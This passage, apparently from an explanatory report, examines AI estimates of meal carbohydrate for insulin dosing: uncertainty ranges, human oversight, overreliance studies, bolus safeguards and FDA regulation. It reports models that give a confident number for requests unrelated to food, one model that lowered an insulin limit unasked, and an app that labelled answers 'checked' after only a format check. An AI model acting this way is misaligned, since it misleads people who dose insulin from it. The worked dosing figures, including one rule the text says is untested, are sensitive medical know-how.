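For the 40 g cheese sandwich in Street's study, Claude's answers had a standard deviation of 0.3% of their average, so about 95% of them should fall between 27.8 and 28.2 g.

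The spread can still help build a proper interval. *Repairing Shape-Prior Shortcuts in Long-Range Single-Shot Fringe Projection Profilometry* (2026) explains, for a 3D measurement technique, that conformal prediction can use any rough signal of uncertainty, multiplied by a learned factor. A developer could use the spread of five answers as the signal and learn the factor from weighed meals. The factor would have to be about 140 for the interval to cover the sandwich, which would stretch the interval for a typical 60 g meal to 200 g either side. In practice, the sandwich would be among the 10% of meals that the intervals miss.

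### Turning 30 to 65 g into units

At 10 g per unit, an estimate of "45 g, probably 30 to 65 g" means a dose of 4.5 units, with a range of 3 to 6.5 units. The table shows where glucose would settle for the adult in the earlier examples, who aims for 6.7 mmol/L and whose glucose shifts by 0.25 mmol/L per gram.

| Dose | Meal contains 30 g | Meal contains 45 g | Meal contains 65 g |
|---|---|---|---|
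| 3 units | 6.7 mmol/L | 10.5 mmol/L | 15.5 mmol/L |
| 4.5 units | 3.0 mmol/L | 6.7 mmol/L | 11.7 mmol/L |
| 6.5 units | Dangerously low | 1.7 mmol/L | 6.7 mmol/L |

Dosing from the low end makes most sense when hypoglycaemia would be especially likely or hard to treat, for example when glucose is already near 4 mmol/L, exercise is planned, it is bedtime or a child may not finish the meal. If this adult always dosed that way, their glucose would be 3.8 mmol/L too high after every meal that really contained 45 g.

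A compromise is to dose for the low end of the range plus the person's largest safe error, which is about 11 g for this adult. The dose would then be about 4 units, for 41 g. Glucose would settle at about 4.2 mmol/L if the meal contained 30 g and 13 mmol/L if it contained 65 g. This calculation has not been tested as a dosing rule and depends on correct personal settings, so it is something to work out with a diabetes team before trying it.

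A later correction has to subtract insulin that is still active. If glucose is 11.7 mmol/L two hours after the meal and 1 unit of the first dose is still working, the person needs 1 more unit rather than the full correction of 2. The calculator that Kavak and colleagues describe makes this subtraction and caps the total dose. However, it assumes that insulin acts for three to four hours when it can act for up to five, so a late correction could still be slightly too large. On an automated pump, a full manual correction could duplicate insulin that the algorithm is already adding.

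An estimate that says a meal's carbohydrate is "probably" within a range should also give the probability. If a 90% interval misses equally often on each side, 5% of meals contain less carbohydrate than its low end. A person who eats three meals a day and always doses insulin for the low end would still take too much at about 55 meals a year, though usually only a little too much.

### When an app should give no number

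Sometimes a range is useless. If a glass of cola could be regular or diet, and the app estimates "17 g, probably 0 to 35 g", the 17 g figure is wrong in both cases, so the app should ask which it is. If the range for a casserole runs from 20 to 120 g, the adult's dose could be from 2 to 12 units, so the app should withhold the figure and ask for a recipe or a weight.

An app should also decline to give an estimate when a photo is unlike those in its tests. Lian tried an automatic check that compares each photo with the training photos. It flagged 95.5% of the studio photos, 74.2% of the single whole foods and 97.0% of the tray set, but only 1.4% of new cafeteria photos. Among the studio photos, however, similarity to the training photos didn't predict which estimates had large errors. An app can therefore use such a check to decide when to decline, but not how wide to make the interval.

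Some models give a number even when there is no food. Dhaliwal and colleagues sent their two models 500 requests unrelated to meals. Before any nutrition training, the models answered 33% and 42% of them with a carbohydrate estimate. Training by example raised the smaller model's rate to 73%, whereas one version of the critic method cut it to 7.6%. Another version, which imposed a very large penalty for giving no number, left it at 29.2%. The researchers suspect that the penalty taught the model to give a number whatever the request.

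Roche's glucose forecasts set a precedent for withholding an estimate. According to Accu-Chek's *Explore predictions with the mySugr app*, the app gives no forecast when glucose is already low, because the user needs to focus on treating it. It also pauses the forecast for 20 minutes after the user logs carbohydrate or insulin.

If an app refuses to give an estimate, a hungry person may ask a chatbot that always answers. The app can reduce that risk by asking the person to weigh a dish they eat often, just once. In Lian's studio photos, one photo with a known weight cut the average weight error for other portions of the same food from 42.6 to 28.3 g. The plate and camera stayed the same, so the gain at home would probably be smaller.

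### Do people understand and use ranges?

One objection is that a range confuses people, or that they ignore it and use the middle number. No published trial appears to have had people with diabetes dose insulin from a displayed carbohydrate range, so the evidence comes from studies of related decisions.

In *Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025), 108 people answered 20 questions each about meal choices for diabetes, first alone and then with AI advice. When the advice was wrong, people abandoned 94 of the 203 answers they had initially got right. Each participant then saw one of six kinds of support. The 18 who saw the AI's confidence levels made significantly better decisions, following correct advice more often and wrong advice less. One participant commented, "I wasn't sure if I should trust the confidence level". That doubt was reasonable, because such scores track accuracy poorly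 in food estimation. The groups were small and nobody chose a dose, so the result is encouraging but weak support for showing uncertainty to people who inject insulin.

Studies in other fields have found mixed reactions to ranges. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reviews studies of environmental health risks in which 25 to 49% of participants saw a range as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8 to 20% saw the opposite. In focus groups about breast screening, a confidence interval confused women with less education and reduced their trust, but women with more education generally wanted to see it.

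*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* advises against always showing patients the uncertainty around a predicted risk. One reason is that a 30% risk of death already expresses uncertainty, so a range around it adds a second layer. This argument is weaker for carbohydrate estimates, because "45 g" alone expresses no uncertainty.

People with low literacy may still be able to use glucose forecasts. *Personal Health Oracle* (2019) describes a pilot of GlucOracle, an app that predicts glucose after a meal for people with type 2 diabetes. Members of an online diabetes community and people from a poorer community with low literacy both found the forecasts useful for adjusting meals. The pilot did not establish what form the forecasts should take.

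Design can reduce the confusion, for example by linking uncertainty to an action. Under the Accu-Chek guide, users may act on forecasts for the next 45 minutes but should only prepare for what is forecast beyond that. Longer bars on the graph mean greater uncertainty, although the guide gives no figure for how often glucose falls outside them. A carbohydrate app could similarly display "9 in 10 meals like this contain 30 to 65 g" and add "weigh the rice for a narrower range". Before release, the developer could ask users what dose they would take and why, which would reveal misunderstandings that a satisfaction survey would miss.

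Someone who ignores an accurate range still doses for 45 g, as they would have without it. An inaccurate range is more dangerous, because a careful person may trust it and not check the estimate.

### What a public accuracy statement should contain

An interval helps users judge the estimate for one meal, but people and clinicians also need a public statement of how an app performed in tests to decide whether to use it at all. The entries below are invented but describe a plausible app.

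| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Version | App 4.2 with the model release of 3 September 2026, on phones with a depth sensor |
| Foods tested | 1,200 meals from users' food diaries, averaging 58 g of carbohydrate; 40% mixed dishes; no soups |
| Reference used | Weighed ingredients and a named food table; total carbohydrate, including fibre |
| Error in grams | Bias 1 g too high; mean absolute error 9 g; limits of agreement from 22 g too low to 24 g too high |
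| Large errors | More than 20 g too high on 60 meals (5%); more than 20 g too low on 44 meals (3.7%) |
| Intervals | The 90% range held the true value for 89% of all meals and 81% of mixed dishes |
| No answer | 6% of photos |

An advertisement could truthfully give this app's average error as 9 g. But the row on large errors shows that someone who uses it three times a day would get an estimate more than 20 g too high about once a week. Rhyner and colleagues provided similarly useful information about GoCARB, reporting both its average error and that 92 of 114 estimates were less than 20 g off.

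An app's error statement should include the share of photos for which it gave no estimate, because an app can lower its average error by skipping difficult meals. Lian lists a published weight error of 45.1 g for DietAI24, a research system that links a general AI model to a US food database, and notes that the system succeeded on only 84.2% of images.

The statement should also confirm that the test meals were new to the model. In the cafeteria data, researchers often photographed the same plate several times as they added food. When Lian picked test dishes at random, 84% had a near-duplicate among the training photos, and the average weight error was 19.7 g. On a test set where only 6% of dishes had a near-duplicate, the average error was 24.8 g.

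## Human oversight: who can catch a wrong estimate

A person can prevent a dosing error caused by a wrong carbohydrate estimate only if they see the estimate before the bolus, can tell that it is wrong, and can change the dose. These conditions are adapted from a more general account in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), which argues that a person overseeing an AI system needs power over the system or its effects, enough knowledge of the situation, self-control and the right intentions.

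Someone about to eat usually has the right intentions, because they want to avoid low blood sugar, but their self-control is less certain. Sterz and colleagues include in self-control the ability to keep paying attention, which a dull supervisory job can make impossible. Checking photo estimates becomes that kind of job by the thousandth one of the year, after hundreds have caused no trouble.

### User, parent, care team and software

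| Overseer | Sees the estimate before the bolus? | Can tell that it is wrong? | Can change the dose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Parent at the table | Yes | Sometimes | Yes |
| Parent elsewhere | Only if the child sends it and waits | Sometimes, from knowing the child's usual meals | Only if someone with the child acts on the message |
| Care team | Almost never | Rarely for one meal, often for a repeated bias | Only later doses, by changing settings |
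| Dosing software | Yes | Only with something to compare it with | Yes, by warning or capping the bolus |

Users have trouble telling when an estimate is wrong. An absurd figure, such as 484 g of carbohydrate for a plate of paella, stands out, but a moderate overestimate looks normal. Users can catch some errors by drawing on what they know about the meal, such as the recipe.

A parent who isn't with the child can correct a wrong estimate only before the child takes the insulin. Suppose a nine-year-old at school photographs a bowl of pasta and the app estimates 75 g of carbohydrate. Her father knows that the school's portion usually contains about 50 g, so he can correct the figure if she messages him before taking the bolus. If she has already taken it, he can only tell her to eat or drink something with the other 25 g.

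A clinician who reviews the data three weeks later is too late to correct the insulin dose for any of those meals, but can find a recurring error. If an app underestimates the carbohydrate in someone's cheese sandwich every time, several such lunches in a month produce a visible pattern of high glucose, provided the clinician can see the photos and estimates beside the CGM data. Without the photos and estimates, the clinician might mistake the cause for a wrong insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio, and strengthening the ratio would make the dose too large for other lunches.

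Clinicians' agreement with an AI system does not show that they would catch its mistakes. In a conference talk reported by AJMC, Revital Nimri, an Israeli diabetes specialist, said that clinicians accepted up to 97% of AI recommendations for adjusting insulin doses. The high acceptance may have been justified, because in a six-month randomised trial the AI's recommendations led to glucose results comparable to those from physicians' recommendations. But clinicians who approved recommendations without reading them would also have a high acceptance rate. Researchers could test reviewers by planting some wrong recommendations and counting how many they caught.

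Dosing software receives the carbohydrate figure before the dose is given and controls the dose, but it usually has nothing to check the figure against. *Comprehensive Analysis of the Real Lifestyles of T1D Patients* found that bolus calculators often gave educated, cooperative patients the wrong dose because the patients had entered the wrong amount of carbohydrate. After this had happened several times, the patients trusted the calculators less and used them less.

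After the bolus, automated insulin delivery can offset only part of a carbohydrate overestimate. *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy* states that these systems cannot mitigate the excess insulin, which is slightly too strong given the results of Gingras and colleagues.

### Two professional statements

Tim Street wrote the *DTN-UK statement on Large Language Models*, which the UK's Diabetes Technology Network published in January 2026. It accepts general models such as ChatGPT and Grok as supplementary tools, for example for a first carbohydrate estimate from a photo. But it holds that they "cannot safely provide definitive medical advice or insulin dosing recommendations". Its nine policy points include the following:

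- People should learn that a model may fill in missing information to keep a conversation going, which can make a wrong answer look confident.
- They should always verify AI-generated information against reliable real-world data.
- Any change to insulin doses or pump settings that an AI suggests needs careful review and a sense check.
- Specific details, such as the weight of the food, make answers much more accurate.
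- Nobody should rely on AI for critical, time-sensitive decisions, especially insulin adjustments.
- A general model cannot replace regular consultations with the diabetes care team.

The statement does not specify who should do the review. For a mealtime bolus, the reviewer has to be the user or someone with them, because the care team won't see the estimate in time.

Street, who sits on the network's committee as an "expert by experience", also ran the study of nearly 27,000 requests. Diabettech presents that study as the statement's quantitative evidence base, although the study came out three months after the statement. The study's data support the statement's warning about variable estimates, but they are not a second, independent expert opinion. Diabettech also summarises the statement as a rule that general models must never act as autonomous advisory calculators for insulin delivery,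 but the statement contains no such rule.

The International Diabetes Federation's *The Geneva Review* (2026) is aimed at developers and regulators more than users. Released in May, it summarises an expert roundtable from September 2025 and is not the Federation's formal position. The experts want people's trust in AI to match its reliability, because trusting wrong advice is as harmful as distrusting correct advice. They recommend that decision-support tools give confidence levels people can interpret. Such levels would help with carbohydrate estimates only if they were higher for more accurate estimates, and in Street's study they were not.

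The Review would also require retrieval-augmented generation, or an equivalent safeguard, for every language model that patients use directly. With this method, software looks up trusted documents and gives them to the model before it answers. The Review cites an improvement in accuracy on diabetes education questions from 72–91% to 91–98%. For a meal photo, a lookup could supply the correct carbohydrate content of cooked rice, about 28%, but it couldn't show whether the plate holds 150 g of rice (42 g of carbohydrate) or 250 g (70 g).

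For continuous monitoring systems, the Review recommends a "human-on-the-loop", a person who supervises the system and steps in when necessary instead of approving every action. This could suit a pump's small automatic adjustments, but it works badly for a large bolus because the insulin is already in the body by the time the supervisor steps in.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Overreliance means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting correct advice. The meal-choice experiment by Chen and colleagues found both. Participants, none of them medical experts in diabetes, chose which of two pictured meals would keep glucose steadier in someone with type 2 diabetes, then saw the AI's choice and could change their answer.

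| AI's choice | Number of answers | Correct before seeing it | Correct after seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1,674 | 71% | 80% |
| Wrong | 486 | 42% | 26% |
| All | 2,160 | 65% | 68% |

The AI was right 77.5% of the time, so participants would have done better by always following it. They moved towards its choices, including the wrong ones, but still rejected many correct ones.

Participants then saw one of six kinds of support:

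- a written explanation
- photos with the foods labelled
- confidence levels for the AI and the participant
- a request to rate both confidence levels themselves
- questions to prompt reflection
- a chart of past results

Chen and colleagues credit both the confidence levels and the written explanations with improving accuracy, although in one passage of their results they credit the labelled photos instead of the explanations. The groups were small, so the study could easily have missed other benefits. Some participants noticed that the AI had reported pizza on a plate that had none, and one of them wanted to pick the other meal because of this error.

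*To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested a task closer to carbohydrate counting. Participants looked at a picture of a meal and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrate with a similar-tasting, lower-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but in a quarter of cases it had failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate. On those meals, 49% of people working without AI found the right ingredient, compared with 8% when the AI's suggestion and explanation appeared immediately.

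Three other designs used cognitive forcing, which slows people down before they accept the advice. People had to wait 30 seconds, click to see the suggestion, or choose an ingredient before seeing it. With these designs, 27% found the right ingredient, so forcing recovered a little under half of the lost accuracy. Across all meals, people with either kind of AI help still did better than those without it (56 to 57% compared with 42%).

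Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. Those who trusted the AI more, or liked using it more, tended to do worse when it was wrong, so high satisfaction scores are weak evidence that users will catch a dangerous estimate.

Adding explanations to AI estimates doesn't reliably help people catch wrong ones. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which explanations raised the share of people who followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share who overrode wrong advice was 40.0% without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task unaided. A person can see at a glance that a plate holds salmon and not quiche, but checking whether a meal contains 60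 g of carbohydrate takes about as much work as estimating it from scratch.

In these experiments, people chose meals on a screen, and no insulin dose depended on their choices. In the SNAQ trial, adults with type 1 diabetes mostly didn't follow the app's figure, and *Artificial Intelligence in Type 1 Diabetes Management* notes that many of their entries differed from it by more than 20 g. Piazza and colleagues cite an earlier test with canteen meals in which SNAQ's estimates were more accurate on average than people's own, so someone who lowers an estimate from 60 g to 40 g because it "feels high" may be making it less accurate.

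### Which error each safeguard catches

Diabettech recommends that an app show the food it has identified and have the user confirm it before any carbohydrate figure appears. This lets the user catch errors such as salmon identified as quiche. The order matters because a user who already has a number may not read the food name. Confirming the food can't catch a wrong portion size, and it catches a hidden ingredient only if the app asks about it, for example whether the cola is diet.

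Diabettech also advises against prefilling any field. If the app puts 95 g straight into the bolus calculator, a user can accept it with one tap and hardly look at it. An empty field makes them read the number and type it in. They can mistype it, such as entering 450 for 45, so an empty field works best alongside a limit on the bolus.

User review is a stronger check if the app asks for the user's estimate before showing its own. If they type 50 g and the app then shows 95 g, the difference gives them a reason to check the label or weigh the food. They get no warning when both estimates are wrong in the same direction.

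Comparing an estimate with the person's usual meals catches outliers. An app could question any estimate above the "large" meal size used by Laesser and colleagues, which is about 83 g of carbohydrate for someone who averages 55 g. It would question an estimate of 130 g for a meal containing 50 g, but not an estimate of 75 g for a meal containing 60 g.

Comparing an estimate with earlier entries for the same food can catch smaller errors. If the user has logged a cheese sandwich a dozen times at 40 g of carbohydrate, using the bread label, an estimate of 28 g stands out. The saved figures have to come from labels or weighing, because if they are the app's own past estimates, 28 g will look normal.

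A maximum bolus limits the damage from errors that get past every other check. With a 10-unit limit, the 484 g paella estimate would lead to a dose of 10 units instead of 48.4. If the plate held 55 g, that would still be 4.5 units too many, enough to lower the example adult's glucose by about 11 mmol/L. The limit does not prevent an ordinary 2-unit error, and it has to be high enough for the person's largest meals.

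The AI must not be able to change that limit. In Diabettech's *The world's first digital endo*, Street tested TuneMyBG, an app that packaged pump data for users to give to a chatbot and then checked the settings the chatbot recommended. Given Street's own data, Gemini 3.6 Flash recommended a lower limit on active insulin, from 4 to 15 units, in 49 of 50 conversations. Four other models never changed it. Lowering such a limit is usually cautious, but a model that is able to lower it could also raise it.

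TuneMyBG marked the answers as checked, although it had checked only their format and whether the chatbot had copied the current settings correctly. A correction factor of 180 mg/dL per unit would have passed as easily as Street's actual 56 and would have cut every correction dose by about two thirds. The check ran in time to reject an answer, but it could not detect a wrong recommendation. According to Diabettech, the developer withdrew the app and refunded subscribers after Street published the results.

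### Three ways to connect a model to an insulin app

The possible safeguards depend on how the user accesses the model. With copy and paste, the user asks a separate chatbot and enters the answer into the insulin app. With the user's own API key, the app sends requests through the user's account with an AI company. With a hosted service, the developer or another operator runs the connection for all users.

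| Route | Who can bound the answers? | Who learns of failures? |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and paste | Only the user, apart from any bolus limit already in the insulin app | Only the user, if the error becomes apparent |
| User's own key | The app's developer, through the prompt, repeat requests and fixed limits | Only the user, because the answers never reach the developer |
| Hosted service | The operator, who can also fix the model version | The operator, if it records answers and what users did with them |

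Street argues that the model makes the same mistakes on all three routes, although copy and paste feels safest to developers because their software never touches a model. The one advantage of copy and paste is that the user has to retype the number. With the user's own key, the developer can show a range of estimates from five requests and keep the maximum bolus outside the model's control. But the user may pick a model that the developer never tested, and if an update makes its estimates worse, the developer won't find out.

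The operator of a hosted service can detect a sudden shift in its estimates and return to the previous version within an hour. But a bad update reaches every user at once, and the operator has to protect a large store of health data. The deployment route also affects whether the developer counts as a medical device manufacturer.

User reports of problems are a poor substitute for those records. The International Diabetes Federation cites only 943 adverse event reports for about 950 AI devices between 2010 and 2023, roughly one per device. Some of those devices may have caused little harm, but reports would also be this rare if most failures went unrecognised.

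### Does checking remove the relief?

People use photo estimates to avoid work, but much of that work returns if an app makes them confirm the food, enter their own estimate and weigh foods such as rice at every meal. Such an app might send people like Yao Qin, the NutriBench researcher, back to guessing.

Frequent prompts also lose their effect. *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts* (Everett, 2026) reports a survey of 838 adults with type 1 diabetes who used glucose sensors. Among those on automated insulin delivery, 49% had alarms several times a day, and over a third often or always ignored them. Only 18% of the people invited responded, so the true shares may differ, and a question about a meal differs from an alarm. Still, people are unlikely to read the same question carefully a thousand times a year.

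Making the checks stricter has drawbacks. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people often find the forcing measures that best reduce overreliance frustrating or cumbersome. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of psychiatric risk decisions in which three such measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

The objection is therefore right about constant checking, but an app can limit the demanding checks to a few meals. Suppose someone photographs 1,095 meals a year and the app overestimates 55 of them by more than 20 g. The app requests a weight or a label only for unusual figures or mixed dishes, which make up one meal in ten. If half of the large overestimates fall in that group, about 110 requests a year would give the user a chance to catch 27 of them. The user would miss the other 28 unless they noticed the error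 from a quick look at the food name or by using their own judgement.

Some people can avoid counting carbohydrates at every meal without using an AI estimate. Someone who eats the same breakfast most days can weigh it once and save the carbohydrate figure. Users of some automated systems can choose a meal size instead. *The changing landscape of automated insulin delivery* describes a trial of the iLet in 165 children and adolescents, in which time in range rose by 10 percentage points over 13 weeks compared with standard care. That comparison doesn't separate the effect of simple meal announcements from that of the rest of the system, and in the 12-week MiniMed trial counting did better than presets.

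People who inject insulin have no algorithm to compensate for a rough meal estimate, so they have more reason to keep checking estimates. The check before a late dinner is probably the most important one to keep, because low blood glucose may occur while everyone who could treat it is asleep.

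## Intended use in the United States

In the United States, an app that estimates carbohydrate from a photo of a meal may be a medical device or a wellness product that its maker can sell without any review. Which one it is depends largely on the app's intended use, meaning how the maker presents its purpose, so two apps with the same software and the same errors can have different legal status.

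The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device mainly as a product intended for diagnosing, treating, curing or preventing disease. In 2016 Congress removed some software from that definition, including software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and has no connection with diagnosing or treating a disease. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) divides health software into three groups:

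| Status | What the FDA expects before sale | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not a device | Nothing | Calorie counter or diet log for general health |
| Device under enforcement discretion | Nothing, because the risk is low | Nutrition coaching for people with diabetes, without specific treatment suggestions |
| Device under active oversight | Usually clearance or approval | Software that gives patients treatment recommendations based on their own data |

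The FDA classifies each function of an app separately, so one app can contain functions from all three groups. The agency last updated the policy in 2022, according to its web page *Device Software Functions Including Mobile Medical Applications*. The policy still applies alongside two guidance documents that the agency revised in January 2026. All three documents describe the FDA's current thinking and do not bind the agency or app makers.

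### When a calorie tracker counts as wellness

Under the FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), dated 6 January, a wellness product must be intended only for general wellness and pose a low risk. A food diary that helps users manage their weight and warns them about unhealthy eating meets both conditions, and the agency doesn't consider it a device.

The maker of a wellness product may mention a disease if it claims only that a healthy lifestyle "may help living well with" the disease or may help reduce its risk. One of the FDA's examples is an app that tracks calories and helps users keep a healthy weight and a balanced diet, which may help them live well with type 2 diabetes. A claim to treat obesity is not a wellness claim. A promise to lower the user's HbA1c probably isn't one either, because it concerns control of diabetes.

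The link between lifestyle and disease also has to be generally accepted. The FDA gives heart disease, high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes as examples. Its list isn't exhaustive, but it doesn't include type 1 diabetes. A maker could reasonably argue that a balanced diet also helps people with type 1. That argument is weaker for an app that counts grams of carbohydrate, because people with type 1 mostly use that figure to calculate insulin.

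The FDA states in the guidance that wellness status is not a finding that a product is safe or effective. The agency doesn't intend to examine low-risk wellness products even to check whether they are devices. It accepts that an exercise tracker may be inaccurate, but sees no safety risk in this as long as the manufacturer makes no disease claims. The same reasoning would cover a diet app whose calorie estimate is off by 200 kcal, but it doesn't address the use of the app's carbohydrate estimate to dose insulin.

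### Does the exclusion for medication dosing cover food?

The wellness guidance also excludes any product intended to provide outputs for treatment decisions, such as medication dosing. A carbohydrate estimate for a bolus seems to fit that description, but applying the exclusion to it is an inference. The exclusion comes at the end of a list of blood pressure monitors, glucose meters and other products that report physiologic values, which are measurements or estimates of what is happening in the body, whereas a carbohydrate estimate describes food. *What FDA Guidance Means for the Future of Health Software* (Danzis and Dworkin, 2026) also observes that the 2026 revisions focus heavily on sensor-based technologies.

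Read literally, the next paragraph of the guidance disqualifies any product whose labelling or advertising refers to a specific disease. That would rule out the FDA's own example of a calorie tracker for people with type 2 diabetes. The paragraph and the example are consistent if the paragraph covers only products that report physiologic values, but then the dosing exclusion just before it may also cover only those products.

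The Act itself provides a firmer basis. If a maker intends its carbohydrate figure to be used to calculate insulin doses, the product is intended for use in treating a disease, even if it analyzes food rather than blood. It also cannot qualify as a wellness product, which must be intended only for general wellness. It is less certain whether the maker's intent can be shown.

### Why the decision-support exclusion stops at professionals

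Congress also excluded some software that helps with clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, explains the four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
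3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers fails the third condition, and the FDA considers it a device. The exclusion depends on a professional judging the software's recommendation before it affects treatment. The law makes no exception for patients with decades of experience calculating their own boluses, although they may be better at it than many clinicians.

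The agency also considers time pressure, because it thinks people are more likely to rely too heavily on automated suggestions when a decision is urgent. Its examples of devices include software that calculates a bolus from carbohydrate intake, glucose before the meal and expected physical activity. This software fails the third condition because its user is a patient, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical.

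Under its 2022 policy, the FDA exercises enforcement discretion over simple calculators that help clinicians with routine calculations, such as body mass index. A bolus calculator does not fit this exception, even though its formula is only division and subtraction, because it tells a patient how much of a drug to inject.

A photo tool made only for dietitians might still be a device. The FDA counts a picture as a medical image if software analyses it for a medical purpose, even if it was taken for another reason. Its examples are scans, skin and tissue samples, so extending the rule to meal photos is another inference. The position is clearer for a tool that also interprets CGM data. The FDA treats repeated CGM readings as a pattern, so software that analyses them fails the first condition, whoever uses it.

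### What the FDA reviews in a dose calculator

US law puts medical devices into three classes. Class I devices need only general controls, such as registration and the reporting of serious injuries. Class II devices also need special controls for their type and usually a premarket notification, known as a 510(k), in which the maker shows that the device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market. Class III devices need premarket approval.

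Dose calculators that use CGM data belong to class II, under a regulation for insulin therapy adjustment devices, 21 CFR 862.1358. Innolitics' *21 CFR 862.1358*, a page by a medical-software consultancy, shows that the regulation also covers tools with which professionals adjust pump settings. Its special controls require the maker to:

- show that the dose recommendations are clinically valid
- set and justify accuracy requirements for CGMs and other devices that supply data
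- show that users understand the recommendations
- keep dosing errors to a minimum and reduce the risk from any that remain
- describe the required data, compatible devices and limitations in the labelling

The maker also can't intend the calculator for automated insulin dosing.

Innolitics' *QRX · Continuous Glucose Monitor Informed Insulin Dose Calculator* lists five clearances of patient calculators under this regulation, from January 2022 to November 2025. Three went to Insulet, and one each to Welldoc and Dexcom. The FDA's *TPLC*, a database of products' safety histories, shows two Insulet recalls posted in 2025 and one adverse event report for the whole group, from 2022, which involved a medication error and hypoglycaemia. Having only one report is weak evidence that the calculators are safe, and the entry doesn't show whether a wrong carbohydrate figure contributed to the event.

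Welldoc's BlueStar calculator, cleared in August 2023, is prescription software for adults with type 1 or type 2 diabetes who need fast-acting insulin. The user enters the amount of carbohydrate, and the software combines it with the latest CGM reading, the glucose trend, activity and, optionally, insulin still active. According to the clearance documents on Innolitics, 27 adults used it for 30 days. Their average time in range was non-inferior to the previous 30 days, and they spent no more time with low glucose. The study had no control group, and its 2.2 person-years of use are far too few to measure how often severe hypoglycaemia occurs.

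Welldoc also simulated doses across many combinations of inputs, including inaccurate data from a connected input device, presumably the CGM. The summary doesn't mention simulations in which the user enters the wrong amount of carbohydrate. Insulet's SmartBolus Calculator, for people aged 2 and older, also uses carbohydrate figures that the user enters, according to Innolitics.

### A reviewed calculator with an unreviewed input

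T1D1, a free app from the Swiss company Comerge, is the clearest example of the gap between the calculator and the carbohydrate figure it uses. In August 2025 the FDA cleared it for use without a prescription by people with type 1 diabetes aged 2 and over. A health professional must still supply the glucose targets, insulin-to-carbohydrate ratio and correction factor. The clearance documents on Innolitics list risk analysis, software checks, cybersecurity work and usability testing, but no clinical study.

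T1D1 has no carbohydrate calculator, so users have to get the carbohydrate figure elsewhere. Suppose a parent photographs a child's dinner with a healthy-eating app, which estimates 70 g for a meal containing 50 g, and enters 70 g in T1D1. For the small child in the earlier examples, the food dose is 2.8 units instead of 2, and the extra 0.8 units is enough to lower glucose by about 6.4 mmol/L. The calculator has performed the function the FDA cleared. The food app may also comply with the wellness policy, because its maker never mentioned insulin. If the app isn't a device, its maker has no duty under device law to report any severe hypoglycaemia the child has.

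T1D1 also leaves the user to subtract active insulin. It shows the last logged bolus, but in the earlier lunch example the user would have to notice the mid-morning unit and reduce the recommended 8 units to 7.

The special controls for insulin therapy adjustment devices could close part of the gap for some products. If a photo estimator sent its figure directly to a calculator like BlueStar, the calculator's maker would probably have to set and justify an accuracy requirement for the estimator, as for a CGM. If the user types the figure in instead, the calculator's maker has no estimator to assess.

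T1D1 doesn't fall under those special controls. The FDA cleared it under 21 CFR 868.1890, a regulation written for calculators of normal lung function, because it was equivalent to an earlier insulin calculator in that category. That regulation has no specific requirements for the accuracy of input data.

The FDA's *Multiple Function Device Products* (2020) is relevant when the estimator and the calculator are in the same app. It explains when the agency assesses how functions outside a premarket review affect the safety and effectiveness of the function under review. A calorie counter that fills in a dose calculator's carbohydrate field is an obvious candidate for such an assessment.

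This gap existed before AI estimators, because people have always typed guesses into calculators and the FDA can't review a guess. An estimator differs in that it is a product and can repeat the same mistake for thousands of users. Anyone who sent Claude the cheese sandwich photo from Street's study would probably have received the same low figure. A regulator could require a maker to find and disclose such an error, which it can't do with separate mistakes by thousands of people.

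### UpDoc: conversation on one side, fixed dosing on the other

UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025, uses a language model to talk with patients but limits the model's influence on the dose. According to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, UpDoc is a prescription product for adults with type 2 diabetes, and people with type 1 should not use it.

A clinician enters the treatment plan in a web portal. The plan includes the type of insulin, starting and maximum doses, glucose targets, rules for adjusting the dose, and instructions for non-emergency high or low glucose. Patients then report their glucose, meals, symptoms and doses by voice, text or manual entry, or connect a glucose meter or CGM. A cloud application calculates the insulin instruction from the clinician's settings.

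The FDA requires the dosing logic to remain deterministic after any planned update, so the same data must always produce the same dose. For example, if a clinician's plan adds 2 units to a 10-unit basal dose when average fasting glucose is above target, a patient whose average is above target is told to take 12 units, however they phrase their messages. If a language model chose the dose, the answer could vary between conversations.

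| | BlueStar calculator | T1D1 | UpDoc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Adults with type 1 or type 2 on fast-acting insulin | People with type 1 from age 2 | Adults with type 2 |
| Prescription | Yes | No | Yes |
| Carbohydrate in the dose | User enters it | User enters it | Planned as a later addition |
| Regulation | 21 CFR 862.1358 | 21 CFR 868.1890 | 21 CFR 868.1890 |
| Clinical study in the summary | 27 adults, 30 days | None | None |

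UpDoc's maker tested whether patients and clinicians could carry out the critical tasks safely, and the FDA accepted the results. The decision summary lists clinical studies as "Not applicable". The maker instead argued that UpDoc was substantially equivalent to d-Nav, an earlier insulin-management system for type 2 diabetes. Whether that is enough evidence depends on what the tool does and how large its errors are. The case is easier to make for UpDoc than for an app that doses from meal photos, because a clinician sets UpDoc's dose limits and people with type 1 diabetes are excluded.

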